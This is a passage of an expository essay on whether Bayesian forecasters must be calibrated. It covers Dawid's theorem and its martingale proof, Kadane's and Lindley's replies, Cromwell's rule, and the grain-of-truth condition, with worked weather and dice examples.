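# Calibration in Bayesian agents: what a prior can and cannot guarantee

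## What calibration is and what a classical Bayesian agent does

Calibration is long-run agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and the frequencies of the events forecast. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain, on about 20% of the days when they forecast a 20% chance, and so on for every probability they use. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) cites a study by Murphy and Winkler that found experienced meteorologists well calibrated on the whole. Pundits can do much worse. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's tally of ten-year forecasts from 1985 to 2005, in which optimists gave a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that happened 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that happened 12% of the time.

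A Bayesian agent starts with probabilities for everything it might observe and revises them by a fixed rule as observations come in. Because the rule is fixed, the starting probabilities determine what the agent will forecast after any sequence of observations. Statisticians and philosophers have disagreed since the early 1980s about whether such an agent must be calibrated, partly because "must" can mean several things.

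### The setting

Much of the literature studies one simple case. Nature, meaning whatever produces the data, reveals an infinite sequence of bits, one a day, with 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. Before each bit appears, the agent states a probability that it will be 1. The bit for day $k$ is $a_k$, and the agent's forecast of it is $f_k$.

A forecasting system is a rule that turns each finite record of past bits into a probability for the next one. The philosopher Belot (2013) uses this definition in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, with snow in place of rain. The rule need not be a good one: "always answer 50%" is a forecasting system, and so is "answer 80% after a wet day and 30% otherwise". Vovk (2009) acknowledges in *Prequential probability* that real meteorologists also look at temperatures and winds, which the definition leaves out. The omission is mostly a convenience. Vovk notes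 that one could let an extra signal arrive before each forecast and still prove the same main theorem, and Dawid's own set-up does not limit what the forecaster may know by the evening before.

### The agent

The agent's prior is its probability distribution over all possible data sequences before it sees any data. Bayesians ask at least that a prior be coherent, meaning it obeys the axioms of probability: no probability is negative, the probabilities of all the possibilities sum to one, and the probability of a set of possibilities is the sum of its members' probabilities. When there are infinitely many possibilities, most authors add countable additivity, the axiom that the probability of a countable union of disjoint events is the sum of their probabilities.

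The best-known argument for coherence is that a coherent agent never accepts a set of bets that loses money for certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who assigns a probability of 0.75 to a proposition and 0.30 to its negation. This person would consider $75 an acceptable price for a ticket that pays $100 if the proposition is true, and $30 for one that pays $100 if it is false. Buying both tickets costs $105, but together they pay exactly $100 whether the proposition is true or false.

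Coherence is a mild demand, because the axioms don't require a person's beliefs to match what happens. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane pointed out that a person who is sure of rain on every odd-numbered day and sure of no rain on every even-numbered day is coherent.

The agent learns by conditionalization, which means replacing each of its probabilities with the probability conditional on what it has observed. It sets the probability of every possibility that conflicts with the observation to zero, then scales up the rest by a common factor so that they sum to one. Suppose an agent gives probability 1/2 to rain every day, 1/4 to strict alternation between rainy and dry days beginning with rain, and 1/4 to strict alternation beginning with a dry day. Its forecast of rain for day 1 is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. If it rains on day 1, the probability of the third sequence falls to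 zero, the other two rise to 2/3 and 1/3, and the forecast of rain for day 2 is 2/3. If day 2 is then dry, only alternation beginning with rain remains possible, and from then on the agent's forecast of rain alternates between 100% and 0%.

A classical Bayesian agent has one fixed prior and changes its probabilities only by conditionalizing on observations it is certain of. This excludes an agent that sees a puddle and becomes 80% sure it rained in the night without being certain of anything it could conditionalize on. It also excludes an agent that changes its forecast merely by thinking longer about old data.

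### Priors and forecasting systems

Every prior yields a forecasting system. After a record $x$, the agent divides the prior probability of "$x$, then rain" by the prior probability of $x$, and the quotient is its forecast. The reverse construction also works. Given any forecasting system $\varphi$, one recovers a prior $P$ by multiplying forecasts along each sequence:

$$P(x1) = \varphi(x)\,P(x), \qquad P(x0) = (1-\varphi(x))\,P(x),$$

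where $x1$ is the record $x$ followed by a wet day, $x0$ is $x$ followed by a dry one, and the empty record has probability 1. In the example above, the probability of a wet day followed by a dry one comes out as 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4, which is what the agent had assigned at the start to the only sequence that begins that way.

Vovk states the general fact that each forecasting system that depends only on past outcomes determines exactly one probability distribution over infinite sequences. The correspondence is one-to-one when all forecasts lie strictly between 0 and 1, but not when some forecasts are 0 or 1. For example, the prior of the agent with three sequences gives probability zero to a wet day followed by two dry ones. If the agent sees those outcomes, the quotient for day 4 is zero over zero and supplies no forecast. A forecasting system has to contain some number at that point, but any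 number will do, since the forecasts multiply out to the same prior whichever number is chosen.

The system "always answer 50%" gives every record of $n$ days probability $(1/2)^n$, which matches the prior of someone certain that a fair coin toss decides each day's weather. Another system adjusts to the record, forecasting rain with probability $(r+1)/(n+2)$ after $r$ wet days out of $n$. It gives the record wet, wet, dry probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. Dawid derives this rule from the prior of someone who believes that each day is an independent toss of one biased coin and who spreads belief about the bias evenly over all values from 0 to 1. We will call an agent with this prior the counting agent.

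Every rule of this kind therefore counts as Bayesian. Someone who has never heard of Bayes and follows a rule they made up still forecasts exactly as some coherent agent would, so a theorem about all forecasting systems is also a theorem about all priors. This equivalence is mathematical and doesn't establish what people can do in practice. Kadane thought no one could write down their whole prior over everything relevant, because they would have to anticipate every future discovery in meteorology and decide in advance how much to change their beliefs in response.

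### Measuring the gap

To test forecasts, we select a set of days and compare the average forecast on those days with the fraction that were wet. The selection rule may use past outcomes, past forecasts and the forecast for the day in question, but not that day's outcome. If it could use that outcome, the test would be worthless, because a critic could select only the dry days and report that it never rained on them.

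Let $s_k = 1$ if the rule selects day $k$ and $s_k = 0$ if it does not, and let $N_n = s_1 + \dots + s_n$ be the number of days selected up to day $n$. The gap is

$$g_n = \frac{1}{N_n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} s_k f_k \;-\; \frac{1}{N_n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} s_k a_k .$$

The gap is positive when the agent forecasts too much rain and negative when it forecasts too little. The agent is calibrated on a given sequence with respect to a given rule if the gap tends to zero as the number of days grows, or if the rule selects only finitely many days.

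Suppose the agent forecasts rain over twenty days that run from a dry season into a wet one. It gives a 30% chance of rain on each of days 1 to 10 and an 80% chance on each of days 11 to 20. Rain falls on days 3, 5 and 9, and on every day from 11 to 20 except 14 and 20.

| Selection rule | Days selected | Mean forecast | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 20 | 0.55 | 11/20 = 0.55 | 0 |
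| Days with forecast 30% | 10 | 0.30 | 3/10 = 0.30 | 0 |
| Days with forecast 80% | 10 | 0.80 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 0 |
| Odd-numbered days | 10 | 0.55 | 8/10 = 0.80 | −0.25 |
| Even-numbered days | 10 | 0.55 | 3/10 = 0.30 | +0.25 |

This record is perfectly calibrated in the everyday sense, which groups days by the number announced. If we group them into odd and even days instead, we find a large error in each direction. Errors can also cancel when days are grouped more coarsely. If rain had fallen on five of the 30% days and six of the 80% days, the gap in the first row would still be zero, but the gaps in the second and third rows would be −0.20 and +0.20.

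Which rows matter depends on what someone wants the forecasts for. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, proves that if forecasts are calibrated on each set of events with the same payoff, the total expected payoff equals the total received. An umbrella seller who makes $10 on every wet day and nothing on dry days would have expected $110 from the twenty forecasts and earned $110. A seller who opened only on odd days would have expected $55 and earned $80.

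Höltgen's criterion applies to finite sets, but the theorems about Bayesian agents concern the limit. No finite record determines a limit, so twenty days cannot show that an agent is miscalibrated in the limit. If the pattern in the table repeated forever, the agent would be calibrated with respect to the first three rules but miscalibrated with respect to the odd-day rule.

Each collection of selection rules thus gives its own notion of calibration. Belot works with two very different ones. High-low calibration uses only two rules, one for days with a forecast of at least 50% and one for days with a lower forecast. Computable calibration uses every selection rule that a computer program could carry out. For agents whose forecasts seldom repeat, such as the counting agent, one selects the days with forecasts close to 30%, say between 28% and 32%, instead of those at exactly 30%. Tests like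 these are sharp, meaning that they cut off at an exact threshold. Smooth tests instead give nearby forecasts nearly equal weight, and this difference matters a great deal.

### Calibration is not skill

An agent that knew the long-run rate of rain and announced it every day would be calibrated by the everyday standard. Dawid uses this forecaster to show that calibration alone does not make forecasts good. Over the twenty days above, a constant forecast of 55% has no gap, but it would not have helped distinguish the dry season from the wet one.

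Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, separate the two qualities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. When days are grouped by forecast, the calibration score is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and its observed frequency, weighted by group size. The refinement score is the average variance of the weather within the groups, which is low when the forecaster has grouped similar days together. Over the twenty days, the agent in the table and the constant forecaster both have a calibration score of zero. The agent's refinement score is half of 0.3 × 0.7 plus half of 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.185. The constant forecaster's is 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.25.

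A miscalibrated forecaster can be more useful than a calibrated one. Foster and Hart imagine weather that alternates, wet on odd days and dry on even ones. A forecaster who always answers 50% is calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.25, all from poor refinement. One who answers 75% on odd days and 25% on even days is miscalibrated, since it rains on 100% of odd days and 0% of even ones, but separates wet days from dry ones perfectly and has a better score of 0.0625.

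Adding selection rules brings calibration closer to skill. In alternating weather, the odd-day rule reveals a gap of −0.5 for the forecaster who always says 50%, but it doesn't help with every pattern. Foster and Vohra consider weather that keeps repeating two dry days and two wet days. A constant 50% forecast then shows no gap on odd or even days, but the rule "the last two days were dry" selects only wet days. With enough rules, calibration without skill becomes impossible. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, proved that any two sequences of forecasts that both meet his criterion of calibration must come to agree in the long run. The everyday standard doesn't guarantee this. In alternating weather, "always 50%" and "100%, 0%, 100%, 0%" both satisfy it and never come any closer.

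### Three senses of "guaranteed"

Theorems about calibration often contain the phrase "almost surely", which means with probability one under a stated distribution. A fair coin could land heads forever, but this has probability zero, so it almost surely does not happen. Under the distribution for a two-headed coin, the same event is certain. The phrase therefore means little until one names the distribution, and two distributions matter when an agent faces Nature. Lu (2026), in *One Probability, Two Roles*, calls them the assessment law, which the agent uses to form its forecasts, and the governing law, under which one judges how the forecasts perform. Coherence constrains the assessment law but does not make it equal to the governing law.

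In the first sense, calibration is guaranteed if it holds almost surely under the agent's own prior, meaning that the prior gives total probability zero to the sequences on which the agent would be miscalibrated. Dawid's 1982 theorem establishes this guarantee for every coherent agent. Kadane's believer in wet odd days has it too, because that person's prior puts all its weight on a single sequence, for which the forecasts are flawless.

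The second sense replaces the agent's prior with the true process. Suppose a fair coin decides the weather. Half of the odd days will then be dry, and the believer's gap on odd days will almost surely approach 0.5. The counting agent's forecasts will almost surely approach 50%, and its gap will tend to zero under any fixed selection rule. Its gap will also tend to zero if the coin is biased. This sense presupposes a true process with its own probabilities, but calibration itself does not. One attraction of the criterion, for Dawid, was that nobody has to say what the "true" probability of rain on a given day is.

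The third sense requires calibration on every possible sequence, which the counting agent does not achieve. In strictly alternating weather, its forecasts settle near 50%, but the odd days are all wet, so the gap on those days approaches −0.5. A fair coin produces that sequence with probability zero, so the second guarantee still holds. The third sense is the strongest of the three, because if no sequence makes the agent fail, failure has probability zero under every distribution, including the agent's and Nature's. Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that no prior can guarantee calibration in this sense under Dawid's tests.

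The view that coherence is enough for calibration relies on the first sense, and the view that a prior containing the truth is enough relies on the second. The other two views rely on the third sense. One holds that no prior is enough, because every prior fails on some sequence. The other holds that calibration must be required separately, by demanding success on every sequence under suitably chosen tests.

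## The view that coherence is enough

A coherent agent that forecasts day by day must be certain that its forecasts will be calibrated. The Harvard statistician John Pratt obtained the first result of this kind in an unpublished 1962 seminar paper, and Dawid extended it in 1982. Some Bayesians conclude that coherence is enough, since an agent that obeys the probability axioms is then as calibrated, by its own standards, as it could want to be.

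### Pratt's coin tosses

Suppose that every evening a forecaster in Denver names a median for the next day's maximum temperature, meaning a number that they think the temperature is as likely to exceed as not. Before day 1, they give probability 1/2 to a temperature above the first median. By the evening of day 1 they know that day's temperature, and whatever it was, they choose the second median so that the probability of exceeding it is again 1/2. The probability that the temperature exceeds the median on both days is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the other three combinations have the same probability. Over $n$ days, each pattern of "above" and "below" has probability $(1/2)^n$, the same as each sequence of $n$ fair coin tosses.

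The argument holds even if temperatures on different days are dependent. Heat waves last, and a forecaster who knows this will raise the median after a hot day. Because each median already takes earlier temperatures into account, the forecaster still considers the next temperature equally likely to be above or below it.

Suppose the temperature exceeds the forecaster's median on 80 of the first 100 days. Under the forecaster's prior, the probability of 80 or more was less than one in a billion. Yet the next evening they still give probability 1/2 to the temperature exceeding their new median, by the definition of a median. They can raise the median by any amount, but no record can make them suspect that the new median is also too low. Dawid concludes that a coherent sequential forecaster must completely discount the possibility of being miscalibrated, however strong the evidence.

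The daily feedback matters because without it a person can coherently doubt their own calibration. Earlier studies had mostly looked at people who estimate unrelated quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury, without hearing the answers in between. Imagine a person who names medians for a hundred quantities and thinks that either all the medians are too low or all are too high, with equal probability. Each quantity has probability 1/2 of exceeding its median, but the person expects either all of them or none of them to do so. If they heard each answer before naming the next median, they would learn from the first answer which way they had erred, and adjust.

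Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) state in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that an assessor who knows all previous outcomes always expects to be calibrated. But without this feedback, an assessor judging a set of events whose order makes no difference to their probabilities expects to be calibrated if and only if the assessor regards the events as independent.

### Dawid's theorem

Pratt's argument concerns events that all have the same probability when the agent forecasts them. Dawid's theorem lets the forecasts vary and lets a critic choose the days. It can be put as follows, in the notation already introduced:

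*Take any countably additive prior $P$, and any selection rule that decides whether to include day $k$ using only what the agent knows by the evening of day $k-1$. With $P$-probability one, if the rule selects infinitely many days, the gap $g_n$ tends to zero.*

Ordinary calibration follows from choosing a suitable rule. If the rule selects the days with forecasts between 28% and 32%, the average forecast on those days lies in that range, so the agent is certain that the frequency of rain on those days will eventually come arbitrarily close to that range. Dawid also lets the range narrow around 30% as time passes. The frequency then tends to 30%, provided the rule keeps selecting days.

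The result also applies to events other than rain, and the event can change from day to day. For example, a forecaster may announce a new interval each evening that they think has a 75% chance of containing tomorrow's temperature, and they must then be certain that 75% of the intervals will succeed in the long run. For numerical quantities such as the temperature itself, the difference between the average forecast and the average outcome tends to zero as long as the variance the agent assigns to each day's value stays below some fixed bound.

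A coherent agent is also certain that it will pass many tests at once. It gives probability zero to failure under each rule, so by countable additivity it gives probability zero to failure under at least one rule in any countable list. The rules a computer program could carry out form such a list. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid told Vovk and Shafer that his later interest in computable rules came from wanting a broad but countable collection of tests, and had little to do with computing.

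The list cannot contain every rule. Suppose the agent is certain that a fair coin decides the weather, so it forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day. For any sequence with infinitely many wet days, some rule selects exactly those days as a fixed set, and it rains on all of them. The agent assigns probability zero to each such rule exposing a gap between the forecasts and the frequency of rain, but there are uncountably many of these rules, and at least one exposes a gap in every sequence with infinitely many wet days.

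### The proof

The proof needs two standard results about infinite sums. Dawid told Vovk and Shafer that he had learned the necessary theory while working on the paper, and that it "wasn't very much".

Start with a weighted running total of the agent's errors. The first selected day has weight 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, while days outside the selection have weight zero:

$$U_n=\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\,(f_k-a_k),\qquad w_k=\frac{s_k}{N_k}\ \text{ if } N_k>0,\ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}.$$

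In the twenty-day example, the odd-day rule first selects days 1, 3 and 5. Each had a forecast of 30%, and they were dry, wet and wet, so the errors are 0.3, −0.7 and −0.7. The total starts at 0.3, then moves to 0.3 − 0.7/2 = −0.05 and then to −0.05 − 0.7/3 ≈ −0.28.

**The total is a martingale.** On the evening before day $k$, the agent's expectation of $a_k$ is $f_k$, its probability of rain, so its expected error is zero. The weight $w_k$ is already fixed by then, so the agent's expected change in the total is also zero. Probabilists call a process with this property a martingale. The usual example is the fortune of a gambler who makes only fair bets.

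**Its expected square stays below a fixed bound.** The variance of the error on day $k$, given what the agent knows the evening before, is $f_k(1-f_k)$, which is never more than 1/4. Weighted errors on different days are uncorrelated under $P$, since the agent knows the earlier one at a time when the later one still has expectation zero. The expected square of the total is therefore the sum of the expected squares of its terms:

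$$E(U_n^2)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}E\big[w_k^2 f_k(1-f_k)\big]\le\frac14\,E\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{n}w_k^2\Big]\le\frac14\Big(1+\frac1{2^2}+\frac1{3^2}+\cdots\Big)=\frac14\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}=\frac{\pi^2}{24}.$$

This is about 0.41. The same bound holds for every prior, every selection rule and every $n$.

The total converges to a finite limit with probability one under $P$, by the martingale convergence theorem, which applies to any martingale whose expected square stays below a fixed bound. The probability is under $P$ because we took all the expectations under $P$.

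**The average error therefore tends to zero.** By Kronecker's lemma, if the series $x_1+x_2/2+x_3/3+\cdots$ converges, the average $(x_1+\cdots+x_m)/m$ tends to zero. If $x_j$ is the error on the $j$-th selected day, the series is the running total and the average is the gap.

A lasting gap is incompatible with convergence. If an agent's error averages 0.1 forever, its total grows roughly like 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ⋯), which has no upper limit. If the twenty-day pattern repeats forever, the odd-day gap tends to −0.25 and the total falls without limit, so an agent that keeps making the same forecasts must have given that infinite sequence probability zero from the start.

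Dawid uses the same argument to show that, with $P$-probability one, the gap shrinks faster than $N_n^{-\alpha}$ for any $\alpha$ below 1/2, where $N_n$ is the number of selected days. This is nearly the best rate possible, because even someone who correctly forecasts 50% for $N$ tosses of a fair coin typically has a gap of about $1/(2\sqrt{N})$ by chance.

The proof also shows why the critic must choose the test days before the outcome. Suppose the rule could select only dry days. A day with a 30% forecast of rain has a 70% chance of being dry and entering the test with an error of 0.3. Otherwise it contributes nothing. The expected contribution before weighting is therefore 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 instead of zero, so the total is no longer a martingale.

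The critic may use the past record to choose which days to test, but not the outcome of the day being tested or any other information that the agent lacks. For example, if the critic notices that rain has followed two dry days more often than the agent forecast, they may test such days from then on. Now suppose an agent always forecasts 50% and believes that a barometer in a locked room predicts rain perfectly. A critic who could read the barometer could select the days when it predicts rain, and the agent would itself expect to fail that test.

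### What more an agent could want

From the agent's own point of view, it is hard to name anything that coherence leaves out. The agent is certain that it will pass every test in any countable list, including tests that a hostile critic devises as the record grows. This certainty requires only that its probabilities obey the axioms, and the agent needs no knowledge of meteorology.

Nor does it expect to gain by changing its forecasts. Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, describes an argument for coherence by Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the subjective theory of probability. A person who announces a number $q$ for an event pays a penalty of $(1-q)^2$ if it happens and $q^2$ if it does not. De Finetti showed that if no other set of numbers would have lowered the total penalty whatever happened, the announced numbers must be probabilities. For an agent whose actual probability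 is $f$, the expected penalty is

$$f(1-q)^2+(1-f)q^2=f(1-f)+(q-f)^2,$$

which is lowest when $q=f$. An agent that believes in a 30% chance of rain but announces 20% expects its penalty to rise from 0.21 to 0.22. Someone else may know that this agent habitually forecasts too much rain. The agent cannot coherently think so about the forecast it is now making, since it would then already have a lower probability.

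Kadane and Lichtenstein concluded from these theorems that experiments on calibration could help psychologists understand confidence, but that efforts to train people to be calibrated might be misplaced.

### The paradox

Dawid thought his theorem counted against coherence. A coherent forecaster has to assign probability one to being well calibrated, but Dawid held that no realistic forecaster would believe too strongly in their own calibration. Although he cites well-calibrated meteorologists, he thought probability forecasts are rarely well calibrated in practice, as far as finite experience can show. Belot later called the coherent forecaster's certainty arrogant.

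The complaint rests on a principle that Lindley named Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's advice to the Church of Scotland to remember that it might be wrong. If a hypothesis has prior probability zero, conditionalization leaves it at zero whatever the evidence. Lindley thought this unreasonably rigid and proposed an extra requirement that when a quantity can take only finitely many values, each should have a probability above zero.

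The ordinary betting argument does not establish Cromwell's rule, which says that every possible event must have positive probability. The argument rules out only bets that are certain to lose. Someone who gives a possible event probability zero would consider it fair to promise $100 if the event occurs and ask for nothing in return, though they could lose money this way and could not win any. In 1955 Abner Shimony and John Kemeny proposed a stricter principle of coherence that rules out such bets and therefore implies Cromwell's rule.

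The stricter principle cannot hold everywhere, because a dart must hit some exact point on the board and uncountably many points cannot all have positive probability. Dawid therefore allowed probability zero only for events that one may ignore for all practical purposes, such as the dart hitting a point named in advance. He found this version of Cromwell's rule compelling. But coherence gives probability zero to miscalibration, which one typically may not ignore. Dawid wrote that his confidence in the universal applicability of the theory of coherence was shaken.

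The conflict arises only when the rule is extended to infinite sequences. The counting agent gives positive probability to every finite record of wet and dry days, including records on which its forecasts do terribly, so it satisfies Lindley's requirement for any finite number of days. Miscalibration in the limit is a property of the entire sequence, so no finite record can establish it. An agent can therefore treat every finite run of failures as possible while being certain that the failures will eventually average out. Whether this certainty is objectionable depends on whether permanent miscalibration is more like the dart landing on an exact point or like a risk that people actually face, which the probability axioms do not determine.

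### Kadane's reply

In his comment on Dawid's paper, Kadane accepted the theorem but disputed the conclusion Dawid drew from it. He replied that coherence is only the mild requirement that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another, and that it does not oblige anyone else to share them.

Kadane's example of a person who is certain that odd days will be wet and even days dry shows how little Dawid's theorem requires. On the only sequence this person thinks possible, the running total in Dawid's proof stays at zero. Given his own beliefs about weather, Kadane expected that something to which this person had given probability zero would happen within a few days. If a fair coin decided the weather, the person would have one chance in 1,024 of forecasting the first ten days correctly.

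Lindley made a similar point, saying the "catch" in Dawid's result is that the probability in question is the Bayesian's own. He imagined a scientist who is certain that a sequence of zeros and ones comes from a fair coin. After 100 zeros in a row, the scientist still gives probability 1/2 to a one. According to the scientist's own beliefs, they are calibrated with probability one, since the run of zeros had probability $(1/2)^{100}$. A second scientist need not agree, and might well call the first one unscientific.

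The first scientist could do better by treating the coin's bias as unknown, as the counting agent does. But if the outcomes strictly alternate, the forecasts from that prior stay near 1/2. A model in which each outcome depends on the one before can learn to predict alternation, but not the repeating pattern 0, 1, 1, because a 1 is followed by another 1 about half the time. A model in which each outcome can depend on the previous two can learn that pattern as well, and models that look further back can learn longer patterns. Lindley recommended such richer models, but Dawid's theorem gives no reason to prefer them, because the scientist who assumes a fair coin is already as certain of being calibrated as an agent who uses a richer model.

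This part of the reply seems right. The agent's certainty follows from judging its forecasts by the same probabilities that produced them, so coherence has not made it claim knowledge of the world that it lacks. But the agent does act on those probabilities, and telling the odd-day believer that coherence does not guarantee success gives them no reason to doubt their next forecast.

In his reply, Kadane also doubted that anyone could write down a whole prior, since the forecaster would have to foresee even when new discoveries would be published. The theorem also requires that the forecaster never forget anything relevant, a condition that is harder to meet than to write in symbols.

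If he is right, the probabilities that people state are rough and incomplete versions of what they believe. A forecaster who changes them after a run of failures may be correcting a poor statement of their prior rather than abandoning the prior itself. This defence works better for people than for formulas, because a formula can state a prior completely. The counting agent's rule, $(r+1)/(n+2)$, fixes a probability for every possible record of wet and dry days. Dawid considered such cases harmless for another reason. He argued that nobody regards a statistical system for medical diagnosis as infallible, so its users modify or discard it when its predictions conflict with the outcomes.

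Dawid thought that people have to treat their own probabilities in the same tentative way. He also held that recalibrating sequential forecasts in light of one's record is incoherent, and he had no guarantee that an incoherent forecaster would do better. Kadane and Fischhoff later proved a related result in *A cautionary note on global recalibration* (2013). It concerns corrections that depend only on the number stated and that turn coherent probabilities into coherent probabilities. If the person's beliefs include any continuous distribution, such a correction must leave all the probabilities unchanged.

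### What a finite record can show

Dawid had written of abandoning a prior once the agent was clearly miscalibrated. Kadane's remaining objection was to ask which finite sequence of events should persuade anyone of this. A forecaster with a gap of 0.25 after a thousand days could still end up with a gap of zero. The prior also already specifies how to respond to every record, so Kadane saw no reason to change the prior in response to this one.

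The logical point is correct, but the puzzle has a finite version that it does not touch. The variances in Dawid's proof imply that, under the agent's prior, the expected square of the gap over $N$ selected days is at most $1/(4N)$, provided the rule is certain to select that many. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can stray far from its mean, the probability of a gap of 0.25 or more in either direction over the first thousand odd-numbered days is then at most

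$$\frac{1}{4\times1000\times0.25^2}=0.004.$$

Every coherent agent, even one that knows nothing about weather, must accept odds of about 250 to 1 against such a failure. These odds concern a record that people could collect, and someone who had seen many forecasters fail might reasonably think them too long.

Dawid proposed that, in practice, a prior is in doubt if someone names a form of miscalibration in advance, the prior gives it a probability near zero, and it happens. He acknowledged that this resembled classical hypothesis testing and that he could see no clear logical principles to govern the details. In a conversation with Vovk and Shafer four decades later, he agreed that a test that rejects a theory only when an event of probability exactly one fails to occur is "completely unachievable", and said he "really didn't mean probability one".

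Dawid also conceded to Vovk and Shafer that most Bayesians would not recognize the principle behind such tests, which is that an event of very small probability, specified beforehand, should not be expected to happen in a single trial. He called himself "a very untypical Bayesian" for caring about it. His interest went back to twice-yearly meetings at the Royal College of Physicians in London, where doctors and statisticians discussed how to use diagnostic tests well. There he began to wonder when a probability forecast has any relation to what one wants to know. As far as Dawid could recall, Lindley had never been interested in testing Bayesian models and had no answer to the problem besides Cromwell's rule.

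Lindley argued against rejecting a model merely because the data were improbable under it. Suppose a scientist believes that a sequence of ones and zeros comes from tosses of a fair coin. In one case, the ones fall on exactly the odd-numbered places. In another, they fall on exactly the prime-numbered places. If the two sequences are equally long, they have the same tiny probability under the fair-coin model. Lindley thought that the first should prompt a search for another model, because a plausible one is available, while the second should be treated as an unusual observation. On his view, an agent compares models with one another and has no need to judge a single model in isolation.

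This objection is serious for testing in general but weaker against tests of calibration. When it rains on half the days with a 30% forecast, one plausible alternative is that the forecaster underestimates rain on such days. If the prior gives that alternative some weight, the agent will already have begun to raise its forecasts. If the prior gives it none, Lindley's method has no alternative to compare, and the agent continues as before.

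### Learning on average

Dawid's theorem guarantees calibration only in the first of the three senses, that is, under the agent's own prior. The fair-coin scientist, who always forecasts 50%, would have the same guarantee even if every outcome were zero.

Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove a modest result that does judge the agent by the true probabilities. In their example, Alice has a six-sided die. She gives probability 0.9 to its being fair and 0.1 to its being loaded so that a five has probability 1/5 and each other number 4/25. The die is in fact loaded. She throws it once. If she sees a five, her probability that it is loaded rises to 2/17, or about 0.118. Any other number lowers it to 8/83, or about 0.096.

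Alice has an 80% chance of being misled by this throw. Her average probability for the truth nevertheless rises slightly:

$$\frac15\cdot\frac{2}{17}+\frac45\cdot\frac{8}{83}\approx0.10064.$$

The average uses the loaded die's actual probabilities, which Alice does not know. By her own probabilities, her expected belief after the throw is still 0.1.

The result holds for any hypothesis and any observation. Let $\pi$ be the agent's prior probability of the true hypothesis, $\rho_j$ the probability of observation $j$ if that hypothesis is true, and $\lambda_j$ the agent's overall probability of observation $j$, averaged over all its hypotheses. The agent's average probability for the truth after the observation is

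$$\pi\sum_j\frac{\rho_j^2}{\lambda_j}=\pi\Big(1+\sum_j\frac{(\rho_j-\lambda_j)^2}{\lambda_j}\Big),$$

which is never less than $\pi$. For positive $\pi$, the two are equal only if $\rho_j=\lambda_j$ for every $j$, so that the observation is no more or less likely under the truth than the agent already thought.

Francetich and Kreps prove this using a stronger statement about the logarithm of the agent's probability, which they trace through a 1965 article by I. J. Good to Alan Turing. The stronger statement also limits the chance that evidence will badly mislead the agent. At any given time, the chance that the agent's probability for the truth has fallen below $\varepsilon$ is at most $\ln\pi/\ln\varepsilon$. If Alice is throwing the loaded die, for example, the chance that her probability for "loaded" is below 0.001 after any given throw is at most 1/3.

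The result did not surprise the economists and statisticians they asked, but none claimed to have known it already. The more ardent Bayesians complained that it was unnatural from a Bayesian perspective, presumably because it averages over probabilities that the agent does not hold. Dawid has a deeper reason to resist it. He told Vovk and Shafer, "I think there's just data," and said he does not believe that data come from a true process with probabilities of its own.

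Even if one accepts that there is a true process, the result concerns belief in hypotheses, not the calibration of forecasts, and it assumes that the agent knows how likely each observation would be under each hypothesis. It is also of little use to an agent that has excluded the truth. The odd-day believer gives the fair coin a prior probability of zero. The formula multiplies that zero by a factor of at least one, so the average stays at zero.

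## The view that a prior containing the truth is enough

The odd-day believer could learn that a fair coin decides the weather if their prior gave the coin even a tiny positive probability. Suppose the believer gives probability 0.999 to rain on exactly the odd-numbered days and 0.001 to a fair coin, and a coin does decide the weather. The first outcome that breaks the pattern arrives, on average, on day 2. Conditionalizing on that outcome leaves only the coin hypothesis, so the believer forecasts a 50% chance of rain from then on. Under the fair coin, the believer will almost surely be calibrated with respect to any fixed selection rule.

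On this view, an agent's forecasts can actually be calibrated, and not just calibrated in the agent's own opinion, if the true process is among the hypotheses to which its prior gives weight. This condition is usually called realizability, or a grain of truth.

### From the agent's certainty to the true process

Let $P$ be the agent's prior and $\mu$ the true process. Fix a selection rule, and let $F$ be the set of sequences on which the agent fails the test, meaning that the rule selects infinitely many days and the gap does not tend to zero. By Dawid's theorem, $P(F)=0$. Now suppose that the agent rules out nothing that could really happen:

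$$P(A)=0 \;\Rightarrow\; \mu(A)=0 \quad\text{for every event } A.$$

Setting $A = F$ gives $\mu(F)=0$, so the agent is almost surely calibrated under the true process. Mathematicians call the condition absolute continuity of $\mu$ with respect to $P$. The only fact about calibration that the argument uses is that the agent is certain of it. Anything else the agent was certain of at the start, such as passing every test on a countable list, therefore also holds with $\mu$-probability one.

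A grain of truth is sufficient for absolute continuity. If the prior $P$ gives the true process $\mu$ weight $w$, then $P(A)\ge w\,\mu(A)$ for every event $A$, so $\mu(A)$ must be zero whenever $P(A)$ is. The inequality also bounds the true probability of a calibration gap in a finite record. Every coherent agent gives a probability of at most 0.004 to a gap of 0.25 over the first thousand odd-numbered days. The true probability is then at most $0.004/w$, which is 4% if $w=0.1$. If $w=0.001$, the bound is 4, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

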